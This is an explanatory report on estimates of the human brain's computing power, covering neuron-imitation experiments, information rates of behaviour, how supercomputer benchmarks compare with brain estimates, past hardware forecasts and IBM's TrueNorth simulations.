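Experts may also disagree about where the burden of proof lies, and with so little evidence, that can determine their estimates. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed started from simple models that had worked and wanted strong reasons to add anything, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted strong reasons to leave anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a roundworm, thought that researchers should use the highest estimates until they know how much they can simplify.

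### Imitating a single neuron

The largest disagreement about detail concerns what happens inside one cell. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the complexity of a neuron by training a deep neural network, which passes numbers through several layers of simple units, to imitate it. Carlsmith describes the 2020 version of this work. If only a deep network can predict when the neuron fires, the relation between the neuron's inputs and its spikes is presumably complicated.

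The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Such simulations divide the cell into many compartments, each with its own voltage. The researchers sent random spikes to the simulated synapses and trained the network to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

A network with seven layers and 128 channels (parallel sets of units) per layer accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. On spikes it scored 0.9911, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The score is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. A high score can still mean imprecise predictions when spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each spike, and at this score the network would rate an average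 of about nine of them above the millisecond with the spike, though some might be right next to it.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which sit at many synapses and let in much more current when the voltage around them is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together can therefore reinforce each other. When the researchers removed this effect from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

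Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network uses. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is roughly 10 million multiply-adds per simulated millisecond, or 10¹⁰ per second. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

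The last step treats every neuron in the brain as if it were a large pyramidal cell. The cortex has only 10 to 20 billion neurons, according to a count that Carlsmith cites. Applying the network's figure to those alone would give 2 to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, still thousands of times more than 10¹⁷.

A more serious objection is that needing a lot of computation to simulate something does not show that the thing itself performs that much. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's other work. In the neuron experiment, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it was imitating. From this, Carlsmith very loosely guesses that the detailed simulation would need 10²⁴ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Treating the detailed simulation's computation as the neuron's own would have given an estimate at least a thousand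 times too high. Beniaguev and his colleagues called their result an upper bound and thought a much smaller network might exist.

In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues got good results with a simpler model, which imitated a detailed simulation of a different pyramidal cell receiving inputs like those in a living brain. The model added up the inputs, applied a single nonlinear operation, and predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because they used different cells and inputs. But together they suggest that much of the larger network's computation might go toward handling unrealistic input patterns or gaining the last few percent of accuracy.

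The estimate could also be too low. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a similar test on simulated human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks of every depth predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The paper attributes this to the human cell's larger and more branched dendrites and its stronger NMDA effects. Figures based on rat neurons may therefore understate how hard human neurons are to imitate, although the test again measures imitation, not useful work.

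Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a better test. If a neuron can do as much as a seven-layer network, an experimenter should be able to teach a living neuron a task that the network can learn, such as sorting handwritten digits. Carlsmith thinks success at such tasks would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do them.

### What nobody has been able to record

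Comparing a simple model of a neuron with real neurons in a behaving animal would show whether the model is good enough. When Carlsmith surveyed the field in 2020, no technique could record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Experimenters therefore did not know which patterns of input a neuron normally receives and could not test a model against the neuron's full range of behaviour. Many results come from slices of brain tissue in a dish, where the usual background activity is almost absent.

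Dendrites in living animals may be more active than such experiments suggest. In 2017, Moore and colleagues reported that dendrites produced spikes five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. It is still unclear how much of this activity affects the animals' behavior.

Neuroscientists also rarely know what a particular neuron is for, which makes it hard to say how accurate a model needs to be. A model could predict 90% of a cell's spikes and miss the few that signal a predator. When researchers do know the neuron's task, they can sometimes use a much simpler model. For example, one locust neuron helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body appear to calculate logarithms, multiply and add. A computer could do that arithmetic directly, without simulating the cell's ion channels.

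Another well-understood circuit has about 30 neurons and produces the rhythms that move a crab's stomach muscles. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit. Very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm, so a model may not need exact measurements of these properties. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot reproduce. A model that reproduces the rhythm may therefore look complete but fail to reproduce the circuit's other functions.

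Even basic quantities, such as how often neurons fire and how many synapses each one has, are uncertain by a factor of about ten. Electrodes reach only a limited number of cells, while scanners that cover the whole brain cannot pick out individual spikes. Synapses start to decay soon after death and are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. The two quantities may not be independent, since a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for the higher firing rates.

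Researchers do not know which rule changes synapses during learning or how often it does so. In a dish, they can reliably strengthen or weaken a synapse by precisely timing spikes in the two neurons it connects, but there is little direct evidence that this happens in living animals. The candidate rules also need different amounts of computation. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse has several interacting variables, which would help it store new information without erasing the old. Carlsmith guesses, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse.

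The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so including them could considerably raise the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kording also said that neuroscientists tend not to study these changes because current techniques are very bad at measuring them. The absence of these changes from most models is therefore only weak evidence that they do not matter.

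Signals outside synapses present a similar problem. Carlsmith expects them to add little computation, mainly because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Research on astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses, shows how better measurements can weaken these reasons. Recordings have shown some responses about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons fired, and signals confined to small parts of a cell, whereas researchers previously thought that astrocytes responded only over seconds and with the whole cell at once. In 2019, Mu and colleagues found that astrocytes in zebrafish build up a record of failed actions and then trigger a change in behaviour.

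Textbooks once estimated that the brain has ten non-neuronal cells for every neuron, but better counts give about one. This correction lowers how much these cells could contribute to the brain's computing power.

### Would complete recordings be enough?

Better instruments would fill many of these gaps. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) predicted that advances in molecular biology would eventually make data harder to interpret than to obtain. Six years later, he and Eric Jonas tested how well neuroscientists' methods work when the data are complete.

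Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. A nearly identical chip ran Atari games. Engineers outside the study had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and used the map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours and each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

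They first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage to learn what each part does. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For some of the rest, removal stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, although this result might suggest that the chip has a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

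Looking for transistors that respond to particular things was just as misleading. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined directly controlled that brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the chip's work and revealed little about how information moved through it.

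Some methods recovered true facts about the chip. An analysis of the wiring grouped transistors partly by function and separated those that store information from one clock cycle to the next. A statistical test checked whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly linked the registers, which hold numbers, to the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the link in the opposite direction when the chip ran the game *Pitfall*. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the results explained how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

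An estimate of the brain's computation has to separate activity that matters from by-products. Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor running video games, and the methods could not make this separation even with perfect data. The chip is only a rough guide to the brain, because it is deterministic, its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons, and a small team designed it. The study also recorded only the start-up of each game and used mostly classic methods. Jonas and Kording thought newer ones might do somewhat better. But several of the chip's differences from a brain, such as its small size and single type of transistor, should have made it easier to understand.

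The simulator worked without any of this analysis because its builders knew the wiring and what a single transistor does, which was enough to copy the chip. Complete data about neurons might likewise be enough to copy a brain, but the copy would not show how much computation the brain's abilities need. For example, the transistor-level simulator was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, whereas ordinary emulators, which reproduce the chip's instructions but not its transistors, run them at full speed.

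### Ten bits a second

A person's behaviour is much easier to measure than their brain activity. Zheng and Meister (2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*) calculated how much information people take in or express during a task. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

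Tasks that need little movement give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to 4.9 bits per second. A few activities have higher rates, including reading (28 to 45 bits per second) and recognising objects (30 to 50), so 10 bits per second is a rough figure across tasks.

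The senses collect far more information than a person's behaviour expresses. One of the eye's colour-sensing cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about 100 million. They also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as much information as a whole person expresses through behaviour.

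A low rate in bits doesn't mean that the brain does little computation, because the rate measures how many different outcomes a person could have produced, not how much work it took to choose the right one. Carlsmith's example is a 240-digit number called RSA-240, the product of two primes. The number takes about 800 bits to write down, and so do its two factors together. Finding the factors took the equivalent of about 900 years of work by a single processor core running at 2.1 billion cycles a second, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ cycles for each bit of the answer.

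The brain has to reduce a large amount of input to a few useful choices. Ignoring most of what the eyes collect still takes computation, because the brain has to work out which parts are irrelevant. The information rate of behavior also leaves out much of the work of acting. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only differences that change the result of a task. It counts pressing a different key but not pressing the same key slightly harder, although the brain has to control the muscles either way.

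Slow behaviour may also have been good enough for survival. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* quotes Zheng and Meister's suggestion that human ancestors lived in surroundings that usually changed slowly. This might explain why evolution did not produce faster behaviour, but not what billions of neurons are doing. Zheng and Meister think the large number of neurons that handle the senses and movement can be plausibly explained, but not the number that handle the few bits needed to control behaviour. Those neurons might be highly redundant, which would favour low estimates of the brain's computation, or they might be doing difficult work to produce each bit.

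### Which errors matter?

A tenfold error in the firing rate or the number of synapses makes little difference to whether computing power limits AI. If the brain's computing power were ten times the estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the graphics chips needed to match it would have cost $1 million in 2020 instead of $100,000, and a large company could have afforded either.

The choice of neuron model matters much more. If every neuron needed Beniaguev's seven-layer network, the chips would have cost $200 billion, not counting memory, buildings or electricity. Errors about learning could matter about as much if the computation depends on ion channels, or on updating every synapse each millisecond, rather than on the number of spikes.

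The most useful experiment would therefore record nearly all the inputs to one neuron, along with its output, while an animal performs a task. Researchers could then check whether a simple model predicts the output as well as one that needs more computation, using input patterns that actually occur. The digit-sorting test would address the same issue by showing whether a neuron can do work that is known to be hard.

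Replacing brain tissue with a device would be an even more direct test. In 2007, Song and colleagues built a model of part of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. It predicted the region's spikes to the millisecond with about 95% accuracy while the rats performed a memory task. If a device running such a model could replace the tissue, experimenters could simplify the model step by step until the animal's performance fell. That would show how much computation was enough for the task and whether the model's errors in predicting spikes mattered.

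If an AI system did all of a person's mental work on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, we would know that amount is enough without measuring any neurons, even if a faithful copy of the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s.

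## How do the fastest computers compare with the brain?

By 2012 at the latest, supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. A single AI chip is now rated higher than that. But the fastest supercomputers manage about a hundred times fewer FLOP/s on some problems than on others, so a machine that far exceeds a brain estimate by one measure can fall short of it by another.

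### Leading machines and the brain estimates

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, comes out twice a year. It ranks machines by the FLOP/s they sustain while solving a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a new machine in Shenzhen called LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. El Capitan, at a US government laboratory in California, came second with 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same score as in November 2025.

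A separate list, Graph500, ranks computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links they follow each second. AI Impacts estimates that the brain's equivalent speed is between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia H100 AI chips took first place with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, according to Nvidia.

Lux, a US government machine with over 4,000 of AMD's current MI355X AI chips, has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, at the precision Carlsmith guessed would be enough for adding up a neuron's inputs. With 64-bit numbers, each chip reaches only about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

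| Machine | Date of machine or result | Speed | Compared with the brain estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 2012 | 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS | Just above the bottom of the TEPS range |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 2.1 × 10¹² TEPS | About a ninth of the bottom of the TEPS range |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Above Carlsmith's range for cells and synapses (10¹³ to 10¹⁷) |
| Fugaku | June 2025 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Within the TEPS range |
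| El Capitan | November 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Above Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network (10¹⁸) |
| 8,192 H100 chips | November 2025 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | In the upper part of the TEPS range |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Above the spiking network, but about 1/450 of 10²¹ |
| One MI355X chip | November 2026 | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (peak, 8-bit) | Above 10¹⁵, but a quarter of Kurzweil's 1999 figure |

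Sequoia's TEPS score also gives a rough estimate of its arithmetic speed. AI Impacts found that eight supercomputers followed 1 to 2 billion links per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. By that ratio, Sequoia sustained between 1.2 × 10¹⁶ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at least ten times Carlsmith's central figure.

Supercomputers had passed the top of his mechanistic range, 10¹⁷, by 2020, when Fugaku entered service in Japan. They reached 10¹⁸ in the early 2020s with Frontier, which Graph500 dates to 2021. Frontier now scores 1.353 × 10¹⁸. El Capitan has exceeded Kurzweil's upper bound from 2005, scoring 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on a version of the standard test that allows less precise arithmetic.

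No machine on the TOP500 comes close to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough to match the brain. Reaching that speed would take 200,000 MI355X chips running at their 8-bit peak, down from ten million graphics chips in 2020.

The single-chip comparison leaves out memory. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes, so at one byte per synapse it could store about 0.3% of the synaptic weights in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing all of them would take about 350 chips, even though one chip can do more than enough arithmetic to meet the 10¹⁵ estimate.

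Computers are also much less energy-efficient. LineShine uses 42 million watts, about two million times as much as a brain.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 1998, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 had a peak speed that high. His forecast was about right if $10,000 counts as cheap and peak speed is the right measure.

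Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. The 2020 graphics chip delivered about 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, so performance per dollar would have had to rise 2,000-fold in three years to meet his forecast. In 2026, a large AI chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers was still only a quarter of Kurzweil's figure.

Kurzweil's estimate does much better if the hardware is allowed to cost more. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) estimates when brain-equivalent hardware would cost $100 an hour, roughly what a well-paid worker earns. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, this had already happened by 2015, and by Kurzweil's it would happen in about 2019. Two hundred of the 2020 graphics chips would reach Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ at peak speed. They would have cost $2 million, or about $76 an hour over three years,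 without counting electricity or buildings. A $1,000 computer used for the same three years costs about four cents an hour, so Kurzweil's $1,000 target was more than 2,000 times harder to meet than $100 an hour.

Sandberg and Bostrom's forecasts depended on how much biological detail a simulation would include. For a network of spiking neurons, which would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, AI Impacts lists their earliest dates as 2019 for a supercomputer and 2042 for $1 million of ordinary computers. The supercomputer forecast was only a few years early. For a simulation that follows the electrical state of every part of every neuron, which would need 10²² FLOP/s, their supercomputer date was 2033. LineShine would have to be about 4,500 times faster to run it. The leading machines became only about a hundred times faster in the 14 years between Sequoia and LineShine.

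The TOP500 leaves out many large machines. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names Chinese national laboratories and an American supercomputing centre that refuse to submit results. Only 27 new machines joined the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI data centres taking most of the new hardware. The fastest machines for low-precision arithmetic are probably well ahead of those in the table.

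AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) shows how wide a forecast becomes when it includes the uncertainty about the brain. It divides the performance per dollar that would match a person at $100 an hour by the performance per dollar of hardware at the time, then calculates how many years of growth would close the gap:

T = log(H / C) / log(R)

Here *H* is the required performance (0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar), *C* is the performance available in 2017 (0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar), and *R* is the yearly growth factor (1.16 to 1.78). Depending on the values chosen, available performance reaches the required level anywhere from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

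The graphics chip of 2020 had a peak performance of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, already above the bottom of the required range. Using 8-bit numbers, an MI355X would reach the top of the range if it cost less than about $38,000.

### Comparing how fast signals travel

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that moving data becomes a bigger problem as a machine grows, because the number of connections needed for fast communication rises faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts suspects that communication limits the brain too, since at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to it.

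Graph500 tests communication within a computer. The computer generates a large random network and picks 64 starting points. From each one, it visits every node one link away, then every node two links away, and so on until it can reach no more. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain cannot take this test, so AI Impacts estimates its score by treating neurons as nodes and synapses as links, and counting a link as followed whenever a spike crosses a synapse.

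AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The low figure is for a brain with 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each carry 0.1 spikes a second, and the high figure is for one with 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 2 spikes a second. The supercomputer record at the time was Sequoia's 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the estimate put the brain somewhere between slightly slower than the best supercomputer and about thirty times faster.

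AI Impacts presents this as a relatively independent check on estimates in FLOP/s, because spikes are easier to count than whatever operations the brain performs. But Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate also multiplies synapses by firing rate, so the check is less independent than AI Impacts suggests. Using TEPS still avoids guessing how many FLOP each spike is worth, and it tests computers on something closer to the brain's pattern of communication.

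The method also makes several assumptions:

- It ignores communication inside neurons, so it could be too low if dendrites do a lot of work.
- It assumes that following one link conveys as much information as one spike. One of the researchers expected any error here to be smaller than a factor of two.
- It uses the average firing rate of neurons as the average rate at synapses. The two differ if neurons that fire often have unusually many or few synapses.
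- It assumes that the shape of the network matters little. The test networks average 32 links per node, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses.

The H100 cluster searched a network with 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion links. The brain has about a twentieth as many nodes but five to nine times as many links, if AI Impacts' synapse estimate is right. To match the cluster's 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, each synapse would need to carry an average of 1.3 to 2.3 spikes per second. Lennie's energy calculations suggest that neurons in the cortex average less than one spike per second, so the cluster is probably faster than the brain by this measure. But if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.4 spikes per second would match the cluster.

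The cluster could still fail to simulate a brain in real time. The benchmark measures how many links a machine follows per second, not how long each message takes. NVIDIA's software uses the network more efficiently by bundling many small messages before sending them. A simulation can't wait as long for a full bundle, because a spike that should arrive within milliseconds is of little use if it arrives late.

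AI Impacts also converted the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s, using the ratio it had found in the eight supercomputers, and got 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Frontier follows only about 0.02 billion links per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s, and converting with that ratio gives 8 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The original estimate therefore depended more on the computers of its time than on the brain, since it rises more than eightyfold without any new information about the brain, only because Frontier does more arithmetic relative to communication than the earlier machines did.

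### Has the price fallen as predicted?

In 2015, a billion TEPS cost about 26 cents an hour, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Katja Grace assumed that TEPS per dollar would rise tenfold every four years, which she called a "fairly wild guess". At that rate, the low estimate would take about 7 years to fall to $100 an hour, a factor of 47, and the high estimate would take about 13 years, a factor of 1,700. Grace gave a range of seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

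In the H100 record, each chip contributed about 5 × 10¹⁰ TEPS, so matching the brain would take 360 chips at the low end of the estimate and 12,800 at the high end. For the total cost to fall below $100 an hour, each H100 would have to rent for less than 28 cents an hour at the low end and less than one cent at the high end.

At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for an H100, including its share of the network, matching the brain would cost between $720 and $25,600 an hour. That is about 6.5 times cheaper than in 2015, while the assumed trend would have made it about 400 times cheaper by November 2025. For the trend to have held, an H100 would have to rent for about three cents an hour. The low end of Grace's forecast was due in 2022, and at any rent above 28 cents an hour it has still not been met. The high end is not due until 2029, but meeting it would require prices to fall much faster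 than this calculation suggests they have so far.

This test assumes that the cluster's speed divides evenly among its chips and that a smaller or larger cluster would be just as efficient. Small networks can be much cheaper to search. Graph500 lists a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada card that searched a network of about 8 million nodes at 2.65 × 10¹¹ TEPS, about five times the speed of each H100 in the record cluster. At that speed, 68 workstations would match the low brain estimate, and they would meet Grace's target if each rented for $1.47 an hour. But the network was small enough that the workstation didn't need to communicate with other machines. A network the size of a brain would have to be spread over many cards, and the links between them would slow the search.

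### Why peak speed misleads

A computer's peak speed is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. On the standard TOP500 benchmark, LineShine sustains about 80% of its peak and El Capitan about 64%. These high percentages are possible because the benchmark's equations are dense, meaning nearly every variable appears in every equation. A processor can therefore use each number it fetches from memory in many calculations before it needs another.

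Another benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a sparse system of equations, meaning each variable appears in only a few of the equations. The processor typically does one multiplication and one addition with each number it fetches, then has to wait for the next. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁶, each 1% of the machine's standard score.

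Machine design makes a large difference to performance on sparse equations. Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's standard score but solves sparse equations nearly as fast, at 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Its HPCG result is 3.0% of its peak, compared with 0.6% for El Capitan and 0.3% for Aurora, another American supercomputer.

El Capitan has at least three defensible speeds: 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on sparse equations, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ on dense ones, and 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on dense ones with less precise arithmetic. The highest is almost a thousand times the lowest. The machine far exceeds Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, on both dense measures but falls just short of it on the sparse one.

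Simulating a brain would probably be more like running HPCG, the sparse benchmark, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. But HPCG may underestimate how fast a computer could run the simulation, because it uses 64-bit numbers. With 8-bit synaptic weights, the computer would move only an eighth as much data for each weight.

### Could a gaming chip run a brain-like system?

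Readers of Steven Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* disagreed about whether a gaming chip, which is fastest at dense arithmetic, could handle the sparse operations of a brain-like system.

One commenter's estimate of about a hundred Nvidia 4090 cards, based on memory traffic, holds if each synapse carries one spike per second and the computer reads the synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second, 16 cards would be enough. But a sparse network also has to record where each synapse leads. Giving each of 10¹¹ neurons its own number takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, on top of the single byte for the weight. Without some way to shorten these addresses, memory traffic rises almost sixfold and about 90 cards are needed.

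Treating the network as dense, with an entry for every possible connection, would remove the need for addresses but waste nearly all the computation. The table for 10¹¹ neurons would have 10²² entries, and 10¹⁴ synapses would fill only one in a hundred million of them.

Running many copies of the same network at once can make better use of the arithmetic units, because the computer can fetch each weight once and use it for every copy that needs it. This fits the estimate in *Brain Efficiency* that a thousand graphics processors could run a thousand instances. That averages one processor per instance, but one processor couldn't necessarily run an instance by itself. The saving shrinks if different neurons fire in each copy, or if each copy learns and its weights change.

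Better software may also help. NVIDIA attributes its Graph500 record partly to a program that lets graphics chips send messages to each other without going through the main processors. *Graph Traversal on Tensor Cores* (Elbek and Kaya, 2026) presents a framework for running this kind of search on the parts of a graphics chip built for dense arithmetic.

AI developers can also avoid most of the problem by not copying the brain's wiring. Image and language models mostly use dense operations, which suit graphics chips. The need for sparse operations is therefore a strong objection to running a copy of a brain on a gaming chip, but a much weaker objection to running an AI system with the same abilities on one.

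### Enough hardware for what?

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the largest supercomputers are more than fast enough at arithmetic. LineShine sustains 22 times that rate even on sparse equations. If the requirement is 10¹⁷, LineShine reaches 22 times that rate on dense equations but only about a fifth of it on sparse ones. If the requirement is 10²¹, LineShine falls far short on both.

This comparison suggests that a large supercomputer probably has enough computing power to run a system of human ability, although training one could take far more. It doesn't show that such a system exists or that anybody could write one. The benchmarks measure how fast a machine solves equations or follows links, and a machine can do both very fast without being able to understand a sentence. Sequoia exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2012, but nobody had software that could use it to do a person's mental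 work.

AI Impacts argued in 2017 that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as human-level hardware. The period when that hardware was likely to arrive had already begun, but human-level AI had not appeared, which was some evidence against hardware mattering that much. The evidence was modest because AI Impacts gave only a 30% chance that human-level hardware was already available for about what a human costs.

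## What did IBM's TrueNorth simulations and chips show?

In October 2012, researchers from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used Sequoia, one of the two fastest supercomputers at the time, to simulate a network with about as many synapses as a human brain. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The network was a model of TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM was designing, so the slowdown doesn't measure how far computers were from matching the brain. By 2014 IBM had built the chip, which ran networks of the same kind in real time on less than a tenth of a watt.

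### How a TrueNorth core works

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for TrueNorth through a programme called SyNAPSE, which aimed for a machine with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. The chip is made of many identical cores. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes a core with 256 inputs, 256 neurons, and a 256 × 256 grid of synapses between them. For each pair of input and neuron, a single bit records whether the input reaches the neuron, so the grid takes 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

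The core works in steps of one millisecond, called ticks. If a spike is due at input 7, and row 7 has ones in columns 3 and 90, neurons 3 and 90 each add a weight to their voltage. The weight depends on the type of input, because each synapse is stored as one bit and can't hold a separate weight. After the core processes all 256 inputs, each neuron's voltage leaks by a set amount, and the neuron fires if its voltage exceeds the threshold. Its spike travels to a single input, on the same core or any other, and waits there until the tick when it is due.

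This design avoids most of the memory traffic that slows down ordinary computers, because the synapses and voltages stay in their core and only spikes leave it. An input that receives no spike causes almost no work.

The neurons are much simpler than real ones. Each sends its spikes to only one input, so it can reach at most 256 other neurons, all on the same core, while a real neuron's axon leads to thousands of synapses. Each synapse has one bit, well below the 4.7 bits in the estimate that Carlsmith cites. The synapses also could not learn. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, the project's leader, Dharmendra Modha (2014), still described learning on the chip as a future addition.

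### The two simulations of 2012

IBM wrote a program called Compass to simulate TrueNorth cores on ordinary computers, so its engineers could check the design and write applications before they had any chips. They designed the program and the chip to produce exactly the same spikes.

Compass divides the cores among the computer's processors and goes through three phases for every tick:

- In the synapse phase, each processor finds the inputs with a spike due and passes the spike along that row of the grid.
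- In the neuron phase, it updates the voltages and works out which neurons fire. It then bundles the spikes that are going to the same distant part of the computer into one message.
- In the network phase, the parts of the computer work out how many messages each should expect, receive them, and put every spike in the right place for a later tick.

The first large run used 262,144 processors in 16 racks of IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. It simulated 256 million cores, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. The neurons fired 8.1 times a second on average. Simulating half a second (500 ticks) took 194 seconds, 388 times slower than real time.

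Sequoia was the same kind of machine with six times as many racks. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10¹⁴*, used all 1,572,864 of its processors to simulate 2.084 billion cores. With 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses per core, the simulation had 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses. They again simulated 500 ticks, or half a second. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so this took 771 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At that speed, simulating a day would have taken more than four years.

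Sequoia had more than enough memory for the synapses. At one bit each, they took up about 17 terabytes, roughly 1% of its 1.5 petabytes. IBM's previous simulator had used 32 times as much storage per synapse, which would have filled about a third of its memory.

In the second run, each part of Sequoia simulated only 1.3 times as many cores as in the first, but the slowdown was four times as large. The size of the machine doesn't explain this, because the run time stayed almost constant as the researchers went from one rack to 96. The second network may have been more active, which would have slowed the simulation because the synapse phase takes longer when there are more spikes to pass on. If so, the slowdown depends on the network's activity as well as on the computer.

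### A chip design wired like a macaque

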